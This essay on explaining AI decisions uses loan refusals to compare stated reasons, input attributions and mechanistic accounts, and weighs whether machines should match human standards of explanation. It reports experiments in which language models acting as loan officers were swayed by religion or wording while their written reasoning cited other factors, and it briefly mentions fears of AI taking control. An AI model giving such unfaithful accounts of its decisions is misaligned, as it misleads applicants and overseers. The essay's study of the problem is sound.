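# Explaining AI decisions: whether machines should meet a standard people often fail, and what explaining a deep network would require

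## What it means to explain a decision

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. It matters most when the output is a decision about somebody, such as whether they get a loan, a job interview or bail. Lenders, employers and public agencies now make some of these decisions with neural networks, which are programs that learn their own rules from past examples. Such a network is usually called a black box because people can see what goes in and what comes out, but often nobody, including its builders, can follow how it got from an application to a refusal.

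Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. She reports her income, her debts and how long she has had credit. A neural network scores the application, the bank turns her down because of the score, and she asks why.

### Three answers she might get

The bank could give her stated reasons, which are whatever reasons a decider, human or machine, offers when asked why it made a decision. A typical one is "Your debts are too high for your income." If a language model, a network that reads and writes text, made the decision, it can write the reasons itself, which makes them a self-explanation.

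Or the bank could give her a list of the inputs that counted most. Input attribution produces such a list by giving each entry on her form a number for its share in the score. Her debts might count most heavily against her, followed by her short credit history, while her income counts slightly in her favour. Sarpong and Commey (2026) caution in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that an attribution divides one prediction among the inputs and does not ordinarily show what would happen if an input changed. They add that the numbers depend on assumptions the method's user has to choose, including what to compare the applicant to.

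The remaining possibility is a mechanistic account, which describes the internal steps by which the network turned her application into a score. It might show that some group of units combines debt and income into a rough measure of financial strain, and that this measure decided the result. Researchers have begun to look for such mechanisms in lending. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model had to answer a mortgage application with a single letter of the alphabet, one for approval and another for denial. The gap between the model's scores for the two letters measured its confidence. The audit compared Black and White applicants at each level of credit score, and the plan was then to examine the model's internals as well, to characterise any bias or its absence.

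Different kinds of explanation help the applicant do different things. If she wants to contest the refusal, stated reasons give her a claim to dispute. She might show, for example, that the bank counted a debt she has already paid off. If she wants a different result next time, she needs recourse, meaning something she could change to get one. A list of inputs gives her a rough idea, but it may put her debts at the top without showing how much she would have to pay off, or whether paying would help at all. The bank's engineers want to correct the network when it goes wrong and predict how it will treat applicants unlike any in its past data. A mechanistic account would help them far more than a well-written letter giving reasons.

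Trust is a separate matter, because any of these answers can raise it, whether or not it is deserved. *State over Tokens* (2025), which examines the reasoning that language models write out, warns that text that reads like careful deliberation can make people rely too much on a model.

The answers can also disagree about the same model. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small language models estimate each borrower's chance of repaying, using real loan records from LendingClub, an American lending platform. They asked the models whether each of the 21 entries in a record would help or hurt an application. Separately, they computed input attributions for 250 loans. On the two entries they compared closely, the models' answers mostly matched the attributions. However, Google's Gemma answered that a higher ratio of debt to income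 hurts an applicant, while its attributions showed that high ratios raised its estimate of repayment.

This conflict has limited significance because Gemma was answering a general question about the ratio, not explaining a particular loan decision, and the attributions could be what is misleading. Still, an applicant who received both answers could not tell which to believe.

### Why nobody can simply look inside

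A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers from the application form enter at the first layer. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule (often turning negative totals into zero) and passes the result on. The last layer produces the score. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and a network with more than one of them is usually called deep (Müller 2025, *Deep opacity in AI*).

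A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. They typically start as random numbers. Engineers feed the network past loans whose outcomes they know, and the procedure measures how far each score was from the truth and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many such shifts the scores become useful, and whatever rules the network follows lie somewhere in the weights. An older credit-scoring program might contain a line that refuses anyone whose debts exceed a certain share of income. An engineer could find, read and delete that line, but the network has no line like it.

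The bank has every weight, but it cannot simply read them to explain a decision. One obstacle is their number. A decision tree, a program made of nested if-then questions, is about as plain as a program can be, but no one could understand a tree with a million questions, even though each question is clear. Large language models have billions of weights. A weight is also harder to read than a question in a tree, because past the first layer it no longer applies directly to income, debt or anything else on the form, and its effect depends on the other weights.

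Even the order of the units is arbitrary. The ten units of a small hidden layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. Provided the units differ, each order gives a different list of weights, but every applicant's score stays exactly the same, so two lists that look nothing alike can describe the same network.

### Secrecy and complexity

The applicant may therefore get no proper answer because the bank knows the reason and declines to tell her, or because nobody knows it. Burrell (2016) drew this distinction early on in *How the machine thinks*, which includes loans and credit scoring among its cases. She separated corporate or state secrecy from the opacity that comes from the nature and scale of machine learning. She placed technical illiteracy between them, where the information is available but the person looking at it lacks the training to read it.

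Müller has a similar division. Under what he calls shallow opacity, the bank tells the customer only that the system has decided, even though it could find out the reasons if it wanted to. Under standard opacity the experts are in the dark too. (He keeps the term deep opacity for a further problem, that nobody can know what a body of data might reveal to methods that do not exist yet. That bears on privacy much more than on a refused loan.)

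Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A rule that forces the bank to disclose what it knows would end the secrecy, but it would do little about complexity, because publishing the model's weights would barely help the applicant, her lawyer or the bank's own engineers understand the decision.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. A network may be opaque in practice because it has too many units and connections for a competent person to check, or because its makers retrain it within weeks and the old analysis no longer applies. It is opaque in principle if nobody is in a position to understand it, which they hold may happen, for example, because its layers have no meaning that people can fully identify. They think that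 virtually all systems trained on large amounts of data are opaque in both ways. Their claim about opacity in principle seems less secure than their claim about opacity in practice, because one of their grounds is that the relevant mathematics may not be known yet, and that could change.

 The claim about practice is the safer of the two.

### True explanations and convincing ones

An explanation can convince the person who asked for it and still be false about how the decision was made. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out the terms that most researchers now use. An explanation is plausible if its audience finds it convincing, and faithful if it is true of the process that produced the decision. They describe a program that learns from explanations written by people and then writes explanations for another model's decisions. Its explanations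 will read well because they imitate human ones, but nothing guarantees that they describe the other model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers on pairs of synthetic applications meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair, the difference was a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved the other, but never cited religion in its written reasoning. Both times it discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which it treated as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's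 creditworthiness in the approval.

Either text would satisfy most readers who saw it alone. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is modest, and religion came up too often in the six other models' reasoning for Arcuschin and colleagues to count it as a hidden influence.

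A sound argument isn't necessarily faithful either. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be correct about the task even if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way. The applicant's debts may really be too high, but the network may have refused her for another reason. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these tests can vary with the task and the model.

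### What caused the refusal and what would justify it

Müller argues that a customer who asks why a bank rejected her credit application wants a justification as well as the causes. A justification gives reasons that would make the refusal fair. A decision can have causes that don't justify it, or a justification that played no part in causing it.

Arcuschin and colleagues found that two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved formally worded loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones, mostly without citing tone as a reason. They call any systematic shift in decisions a "bias" and leave it to others to judge which shifts are legitimate. An applicant near the approval threshold may have been refused because of casual wording. That wording would justify the refusal only if it helped predict repayment, which the experiment did not test. Conversely, heavy debts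 could justify refusing the same applicant even if they made no difference to the result.

A faithful explanation must report what caused a decision, even if the cause is embarrassing, while a justification must give a good reason for the decision, whether or not that reason influenced it. If a bank offers only a justification for refusing a loan, it shows that it can defend the refusal, but the applicant still does not know whether a more formal letter would have got her the loan. Müller wants the people who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it. He does not expect the system itself to justify them, since that would take more moral autonomy than people currently attribute to AI.

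### The dispute

Much the same complaints apply to a human loan officer. Nobody can trace how his brain got from the application to the refusal. He may cite the applicant's debts when he was actually swayed by her clothes or manner, and he may believe what he says. Psychologists call such a sincere but false explanation confabulation. Few people would conclude that banks must stop employing loan officers. So the question is whether a machine should have to meet a standard of explanation that people often fail.

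Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect a double standard, in which machines are expected to be more transparent than people who make the same decision. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their argument to two premises in order to attack it. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human deciders. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Evidence about people and machines bears on the first premise, but the second is a judgement about what anyone may demand. Someone could therefore accept all the evidence and still want better explanations from both loan officers and networks.

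There are three positions on whether people and machines should meet the same standard for explaining decisions. The first is that they should, so a network's decision is adequately explained if it comes with the kind of reasons we accept from a loan officer. The second is that tested performance should replace explanation. A bank would have to show that its network decides accurately and fairly over many cases, but would not have to explain the network's inner workings in each one. The third is that a double standard is justified because machines differ from human decision-makers in ways that call for more transparency, at least in some situations.

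## The case for holding machines to the human standard

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that humans and machines should meet the same standard. Human decision-makers, such as loan officers, can give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons do not reveal the mental processes behind them. Other people accept the reasons anyway, even when a great deal depends on them. AI systems can supply reasons of much the same kind. Anyone who demands more of a machine therefore has to justify the difference, and cannot do so by claiming that human decisions are transparent.

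Zerilli, Knott and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Nobody can appeal a decision without knowing what it was based on, and even a rough outline of the reasons can help people trust the process. They dispute only the form the explanation should take. They criticise a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee thought it unacceptable to use AI for decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of them, and recognised that this might delay the use of deep networks. It also wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent kinds of AI in fields such as finance, even if these were somewhat less accurate. Under such a rule, a bank might have to replace an accurate network with a cruder program, while its loan officers, who could not meet the rule either,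 kept making decisions as before.

### What human reasons leave out

One of their examples is lending. They quote a researcher who says that much of a human credit decision depends on the first few seconds and on how much the credit checker likes the applicant, so a well-groomed young person has a better chance than an unshaven one. Some of what influences a loan officer may never become a conscious belief, so he could not report it even if he wanted to.

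Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that even judges, whose job includes giving reasons, may not reveal how they reached a decision. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then search the precedents for support. A judge may also state how much weight each factor carried in sentencing, but nobody can see how he arrived at those weights. They also cite a review of psychological research which concluded that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways.

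This evidence makes it hard to deny that the reasons people give can be unfaithful, but it is much weaker on how often they are. For instance, the remark about well-groomed applicants comes from an article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, not from an experiment on lending.

The argument also depends on people overestimating how well they understand human decision-makers. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study whose researchers concluded that it may be impractical, and perhaps harmful, to hold algorithms to stricter transparency standards than less accurate people whom "we delude ourselves to understand". The magazine's writer agrees but adds that someone would first have to show that the algorithms are more accurate, for example in hiring or health care.

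### Three ways to explain the refusal

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues think short, incomplete reasons suit practical reason, which people use to decide what to do and to justify having done it. Someone may spend months deciding which house to buy and then explain the choice in a few sentences, usually by naming the factor that mattered most. They think official decisions have the same form, although the content differs and the stakes may be higher. An explanation that is longer or more technical than its purpose requires makes the decision less transparent to the person it affects.

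They place these reasons within a scheme from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which distinguishes three stances people can take when predicting or explaining what a thing does.

People who take the physical stance explain a decision using physics and chemistry. They would explain a bank's refusal of a loan by the currents in its computer chips or, if a loan officer made the decision, by the chemistry in his brain. This works for everything in principle, but it is almost always too laborious.

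People who take the design stance ignore what a thing is made of and look at how its parts work together. In the bank's network, those parts are layers, weights and perhaps a group of units that combines debt with income. A mechanistic account belongs at this level, as would a neuroscientist's account of how the officer's brain weighs one consideration against another.

People who take the intentional stance treat a person or machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. They might say that a loan officer refused an applicant because he believed her debts would stop her repaying and he wanted to avoid a loss. The bank could describe its network in the same way, as if the network believed that heavy debts predict default and aimed to pick out risky borrowers. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. An opponent who assumes that the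 computer knows the rules and wants to win can rank its legal moves and expect it to play one of the best, without tracing what happens in its circuits.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues place the applicant's question at this third level. She wants to know why the bank refused her instead of approving her, and she expects to hear only the main factors. She is also taking part in a conversation, where good manners and good sense require the speaker to leave out what is irrelevant. Finally, she is asking for reasons, and although an unconscious dislike may have caused the officer's decision, it is not his reason in the way his belief about her debts is. As far as they know, nobody has ever required a human decision-maker to give a design-level explanation.

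The intentional stance assumes that the thing being explained behaves rationally, as *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) makes clear, and this is a weakness in lending. Someone who uses the stance to explain a refusal will look for the reasons a sensible lender would have, such as debt and income. They are unlikely to think of the applicant's casual wording, and if that made the difference, their explanation would be plausible but unfaithful to how the decision was made.

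*Explaining machine learning decisions* (Zerilli, 2020) gives an example that avoids this trap. Researchers found that an image model relied on snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. Zerilli describes this as a belief that snow in an image indicates a wolf, which anyone can see is a bad reason for the classification. But the researchers discovered the "belief" with a technique that analyses the model's individual decisions, not by asking what a rational dog expert would think. The intentional stance gave them a clear way to state the finding, but not the evidence for it.

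### Reasons a bank's network could give

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues borrow four styles of explanation from earlier research, which illustrated them with car insurance. A bank explaining a loan refusal could give the applicant an input attribution, which shows how much each factor counted in the decision. It could tell her what share of people in her income band got a loan, or describe a past customer with a similar record who failed to repay. It could also tell her that she would have qualified if her debts had been a fifth lower, so that she knows what to change. They think the first and last styles come closest to the reasons people give one another.

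These are probably not reasons of the same kind. A minus sign beside "debts" is not yet a reason, because it doesn't show why debts should count or whether the bank considered anything that might outweigh them. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021) argue in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* that courts and regulators want an account of the reasoning behind a decision. If a doctor misdiagnoses a patient, they ask what information she considered and how she reasoned from it, then compare her account with what a careful doctor would have done. People can give such an account, even if they sometimes put it together afterwards, but AI systems at the time could not. A rule extracted from a network might concern the colour of a single pixel, which would mean nothing to a court.

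A decision about a loan application is easier to explain than one about a photograph, because every entry on the form already means something to the applicant. Language models can also now write a good explanation of the decision. The difficulty now is whether that explanation gives the real reasons for it, as the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues showed.

### Explanations that predict

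Zerilli later argued that, to judge whether a decision was justified, people often need only an explanation that is brief enough to understand and lets them predict the system's behaviour. The predictions should be clearly better than chance and hold for cases that are new to the system. They test whether the factors in the explanation actually affected the decision. If heavy debts explain the refusal, the network should also refuse similar applicants with heavy debts and approve more of those without them.

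Zerilli asks that explanations of a machine predict its decisions at least as well as human reasons predict human decisions.

Suppose the bank explains that its network refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income, unless they have had credit for ten years. A tester could use that explanation alone to guess the network's decisions on 200 new applications and count how often she was right. She could then do the same with the loan officers' explanations and decisions. She would also need to allow for easy guesses. If the bank approves 80 per cent of applicants, someone who always guesses "approved" will be right 80 per cent of the time without using the explanation.

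A short explanation can do well on such a test. Zerilli points to a risk-assessment tool in American criminal justice that uses 137 variables. Researchers could predict its results from just an offender's age and number of previous convictions.

Zerilli concedes, though, that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's reasons reflect what moves them, and that those reasons may rarely allow good predictions. If so, a network with a poor explanation could meet the human standard because the loan officers' explanations were worse. Parity allows this result, but it would do little to reassure the applicant.

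He gives two reasons to think machines will do no worse than people. The networks he has in mind are too simple to have deceptive motives, and they are unlikely to be more complex than a human brain. The point about deception still seems right for a network that only produces a credit score, but it is not a safe assumption for a language model that makes the decision and writes its own reasons. Even if a network is simpler than a brain, a few sentences may not capture what it does.

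Zerilli accepts that an explanation can also meet the standard while naming the wrong cause. His example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. He writes that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it accurately predicted the model's scores.

The same could happen with a loan if the network relied on applicants' ages while the bank's explanation cited the length of their credit history. Older people usually have longer histories, so the explanation would predict most of the results, but it would fail for a 50-year-old who had just moved to the country. A young woman who took it as advice and waited a few years to build up her record would get a better score only because she was older. A tester could catch the mistake by including enough unusual applicants, so a good result on typical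 applicants should not count for much.

Zerilli does want deeper explanations in some cases. Engineers need them to repair a malfunction, and anyone might need them if the short explanation predicts the system's behavior badly. Sometimes people know which pattern a system relied on but not why the pattern exists. One medical system linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively. If a bank's network refused an application because of an equally strange pattern that nobody could explain, knowing the pattern would not be enough to tell whether the refusal was justified.

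*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), a more recent paper in the philosophy of science, defends partial explanations. It argues that complete explanations of complex AI systems may not be possible yet, but that people can still gain justified understanding from approximations with known limits. This is easier to accept in a laboratory than at a bank, because scientists can check an approximation with further experiments, while a loan applicant usually has one letter and no access to the network.

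### Equally opaque deciders

Zerilli has another argument for parity, which doesn't depend on how well explanations predict. He borrows the vision scientist David Marr's idea that some systems consist of so many interacting processes that the interaction is its own simplest description. He argues that brains and deep networks are both like this, so it makes little sense to hold them to radically different standards of explanation without a special reason.

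In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner answers a wider set of complaints about deep networks, including that they need too much data, break too easily and are inscrutable black boxes. He argues that these complaints show comparative bias, because critics judge people and machines differently. In an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he calls one form of this bias "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human performance. Buckner complains that researchers examine the machine's performance sceptically but rarely do the same for the human performance they compare it with. In lending, the mistake would be to compare a real network with an imaginary loan officer who knows exactly why he refused a loan.

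*Anthropocentric bias* (2024) extends the point to language models and warns, following Buckner, that fighting one bias by entrenching another will not make anyone impartial. That warning applies to defenders of machines too. Even if loan officers are worse at explaining themselves than people suppose, somebody still has to measure whether a given network is as good as they are. Others reject the argument for different reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, specify two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and Hill disputes the inference from equal opacity itself.

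### When a stricter demand would be fair

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues think stricter rules for AI than for people would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulators should then try to get the best out of it. They saw no similar case for stricter rules on explanation, because as far as they knew nobody had argued that AI could be more transparent than people. Researchers who search language models for the mechanisms behind a lending decision are, in effect, exploring whether it could be, and if they succeed, the question of stricter rules on explanation would reopen.

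They reject several other arguments for holding machines to a higher standard than people. One is that a single algorithm may decide about millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, regardless of who or what decides. For high-stakes decisions, they favour regular independent reviews of both people and machines.

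Another argument for holding machines to a stricter standard is that a bank can dismiss a careless officer but cannot punish a network. They answer that people need such threats because their motives can lead them astray, and a machine has no such motives. They also doubt that committees make human decisions more transparent by having members justify themselves to one another. They cite an experiment in which people more readily let a stranger into a photocopier queue if she gave a reason, even the empty one that she had to make copies, though they admit that a committee is a different setting.

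Their treatment of bias is less convincing. They distinguish bias in a system's structure from bias in the information it receives, and argue that AI suffers mainly from the second, which is easier to correct. They count prejudice in training data as the second kind. But training sets a network's weights, and the weights are its rules of operation, so a prejudice learned from old loan decisions is part of the network's structure, even by their definition. The bank could retrain the network on better data, but somebody would first have to notice the prejudice, and the reasons the bank gives each applicant may not be enough to reveal it.

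### Acceptable or only unavoidable

People may accept a loan officer's reasons only because they cannot get better ones. If so, their acceptance does not show that such reasons are good enough, and it does not excuse a bank from giving a better explanation of its network when it can.

Surveys can show whether people want machines to justify their decisions, but not whether machines should have to. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments with 200 participants each. The short scenarios drew on 100 real cases in Florida and used scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In one experiment a person or an AI system advised on bail, and in the other the person or system made the decision. Participants expected justifications from both and blamed them to a similar degree, but gave the people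 more responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task.

This supports demanding justification equally from people and machines, at least according to people's views in 2021, before most of them had talked to a chatbot that could explain its answers. It doesn't settle what form the justification should take. Participants were simply asked whether they agreed that the agent should justify its advice, and someone could agree while expecting two sentences from a judge and a technical report from a program.

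Zerilli answers the charge that people merely tolerate human opacity by imagining a council that votes to ban tall buildings. The council could explain its decision with scans of its members' brains taken in the run-up to the vote, or it could tell residents the two or three considerations that mattered to most members. The considerations would be far more useful, even if the scans were available.

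He is right that residents couldn't do much with a heap of brain images. But suppose the scans supported the finding that most members had been thinking about a developer's bribe. Residents would certainly want to know that, and it is as short as any official reason. The scans in his example are useless because of their bulk and detail, not because they look inside the brain. The same is true of the bank's network. If engineers traced a refusal through its layers and found that the network had used the applicant's postcode as a stand-in for her ethnicity, they could tell her so in a sentence, without burying her in technical detail.

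## The case for tested performance instead of explanation

Under parity, the bank would still have to give its applicant reasons. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who did much to develop neural networks, thinks reasons are a poor basis for trusting either a person or a network. He would judge both by how often they get the answer right.

Hinton illustrates this with handwritten digits in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. Most people think they can explain how they recognise a 2. When they try, he finds a 2 that breaks their rule but that they can still read, such as one with a vertical tail. If he had watched someone read many 2s correctly, he would trust them to read the one on his cheque. Asking how they did it would add nothing, because they would give him "a bunch of rubbish".

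He put it more mildly in late 2023, in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, saying that a writer who explains why a particular word came to mind is making up a story afterwards, though the story probably has some truth in it. By then he was warning in public that AI might take control from people, but he still did not demand explanations. In May 2024, in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, he gave another reason for not expecting them. He imagined a yes-or-no question on which 600,000 faint patterns in the data point to yes and 300,000 equally faint ones point to no. The answer is clearly yes, but explaining it requires going through the patterns.

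This argument is stronger for a medical scan than for a loan form with a couple of dozen entries, although a network can combine even a few entries in many ways.

Hinton's other example in 2024 was a network trained on old white men's decisions about whether young Black women should get mortgages. He expects it to pick up some of their bias. But engineers can freeze its weights and measure that bias, whereas people behave differently once they realise that someone is examining them. He would accept some bias in the network if it was considerably less biased than the people it replaced.

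### The surgeon who cannot explain

In February 2020 Hinton asked people on Twitter to suppose they had cancer and could choose between a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent of patients and a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90 per cent but cannot explain how it works. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal (reproduced in *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*).

The AI surgeon would save 100 more patients out of 1,000, which makes a ban hard to defend. But someone can oppose a ban and still think the hospital should try to find out how the machine works.

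The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied by asking about the other 10 per cent. The AI surgeon might have learned from data with too many white men, and might consistently do worse for other patients. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 patients resemble those in the data, and the machine cures 95 per cent of them but only 70 per cent of the other 200. Its overall cure rate is still 90 per cent, but if the human surgeon cures 80 per cent of both groups, those 200 patients should choose the human. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* (a misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox) also rejects the simple choice, and relates a patient's preference to how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is.

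Crawford makes a good point, but it is more an argument for better testing than for explanations. The hospital could discover the problem by publishing cure rates for each group.

Hinton also assumes in his question that patients have to give up accuracy to get an explanation. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites four studies that looked for such a trade-off and found no clear one. If a bank can get equally good predictions from a model its staff can understand, it has no reason to choose a black box.

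### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. If doctors may prescribe a drug because it reliably helps, they should be able to use an AI system for the same reason.

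London thinks putting explanation ahead of accuracy can harm patients, because a less accurate system misses diseases and sends healthy people for unnecessary tests. He limits this conclusion to fields where people don't understand the underlying causes. It therefore supports a psychiatrist's use of an unexplained system more than a bank's, because lenders already know a good deal about why people fail to repay and can check a network's reasons against that knowledge.

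*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* replies that medicine also involves relations between people, and that respecting someone means being able to justify how you treat them. The drug comparison overlooks this need for justification. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium works, but she can say why she chose it for this patient. If a black box made the choice, she might not be able to explain why.

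Bjerring and Busch suggest that if AI systems become more accurate and reliable than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with the systems'. Durán and Jongsma (2021) hold that a doctor is justified in trusting the chemotherapy dose a system recommends if the system is a reliable process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism.

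Buijsman explains that defenders of this view mean more by "reliable" than a good test score. It also matters how people built and maintained the system, and whether expert knowledge supports what it does. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test, but it would fail this standard because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. Experts can easily raise that objection because they know the program is judging faces. With a loan network that reads dozens of entries, they may need some explanation of what it relies on before they can object.

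### Krishnan's three answers

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, challenges three reasons for wanting explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes them from a doctor's point of view. A doctor who cannot follow a system's reasoning may not be justified in accepting its conclusion. She cannot tell whether the conclusion rests on bias or a spurious pattern. If she disagrees, she has no rational way to settle the disagreement.

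On justification, Krishnan's answer, in Buijsman's summary, is much like that of Durán and Jongsma: a sufficiently reliable process is enough.

On discrimination, she argues that people can find bias by looking at how outcomes are distributed, and can correct it without explaining the model. The loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues support her, since comparing paired applications revealed a religious bias in Claude Sonnet 4 that its written reasons did not. But such a test detects only the differences that the testers include.

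Her answer on disagreements is less convincing. She suggests that people can reconcile their judgement with the system's if they know which features it considered. Suppose a loan officer wants to approve an applicant whom the network has refused. The officer and the network both considered the applicant's debts, income and credit history. Knowing this doesn't tell the officer whether the network detected a real risk or counted a debt that the applicant has already paid off.

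### When the test rewards the mistake

Good results on a test are weak evidence of how a system will perform in conditions the test did not include. Tesla's self-driving software mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Buijsman notes that engineers generally discover such errors only through extensive testing, because they don't understand the systems well enough to predict the errors.

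A bank's records may also come from years when jobs were plentiful, so they don't show how the network will do in a recession. And the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the network wrongly refuses every applicant who has just moved to the country, the bank will have no repayment records from them with which to discover the mistake.

A system can also be right for a reason that makes it dangerous to use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the standard example, which Zerilli also mentions. The system predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. In the records, patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals recognised the danger and gave them intensive care, which kept many of them alive.

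Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of the asthma patients died, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. A network trained on these records would learn to give asthma patients a lower risk. Its developers would usually test it on other patients from the same hospitals. The asthma patients in that group had intensive care too, so the low predictions would be correct and would raise the network's score. But if a hospital used those predictions to decide whom to send home, the asthma patients would lose the intensive care that had kept their death rate low, and perhaps 20 per cent of them would die.

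Researchers noticed the pattern because a simpler program, trained on the same data, had produced it as a rule they could read. Doctors could see at once that the rule was wrong, without sending any patients home to test it.

A bank could make the same mistake. Suppose its officers had always required applicants with a bad credit record to have a guarantor, someone who promises to cover the payments if the borrower can't. Those loans would have been repaid, and a network trained on data that left out the guarantors might learn to treat a bad credit record as a sign that a loan will be repaid.

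Defenders of testing can answer that this is an argument against only one kind of test. Doctors came to trust aspirin by giving it to people and seeing what happened, and a hospital could likewise run a trial in which the system's advice affects who goes home. The trial would reveal the mistake, but by harming patients, whereas someone who could read the rule would have caught it beforehand.

### An accurate model and a worse result

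Hinton's surgeon operates alone, but most systems that help with serious decisions advise a person who makes the final choice, as the law often requires. The joint performance of the person and the system is then what matters. Buijsman argues that even someone who cares only about outcomes cannot judge this joint performance from the model's accuracy.

People sometimes ignore good advice from AI systems. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked participants, who were paid extra for correct answers, to decide whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They then showed participants the answer of an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time and let them change their minds. According to Buijsman, participants were right 55.5 per cent of the time without the system and 53.9 per cent with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time, although they would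 have done far better by always copying its answer.

Others put in less effort when the AI is more accurate. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests that the better system had made them careless.

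Warning people that a system is often wrong doesn't seem to help much. Yin and colleagues (2019) told some participants that a model was 95 per cent accurate and others that it was 60 per cent accurate. The first group agreed with it 81 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent. Seeing the model's actual record halfway through the experiment had a larger effect on how much people followed it.

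Most of these participants were not experts, and judging hotel reviews for small payments is very different from deciding on loans. The recruiters are the closest comparison, and their results are the most worrying for a bank that plans to keep its loan officers as a check on the network.

### Whether explanations help

If people trust good systems too little and bad ones too much, an explanation might help them tell the two apart. The results are mixed and depend heavily on the kind of explanation.

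Early experiments found that explanations did little to make people's decisions more accurate. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) summarise two of them in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people accepted an AI system's advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate, so at least some of the extra advice they accepted must have been bad. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to predict people's incomes, and found that explanations could have no significant effect on trust and could make joint decisions less accurate.

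Buijsman cites four more experiments in which people saw how much each input had counted, or what change would have altered the result. Their reliance on the system and their performance improved little or not at all. But he notes that in studies of such explanations, people also get no better at predicting what the system will do. He concludes that the explanations failed to make the systems understandable, so the experiments provide little evidence about what real understanding would achieve.

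That reading is reasonable, but researchers could use it to excuse any disappointing result. It would be easier to accept if they also found explanations that improved people's predictions, and then showed that their decisions improved too.

There is better evidence that some explanations help people resist a system when it is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) designed explanations to make an answer easier to check. According to Buijsman, people relied less on wrong answers and did better overall. In Spatola's (2024) experiment, a chatbot gave one group only answers to reasoning puzzles and gave the other group explanations too. The group without explanations relied on it more, and kept relying on it just as much after its answers got worse.

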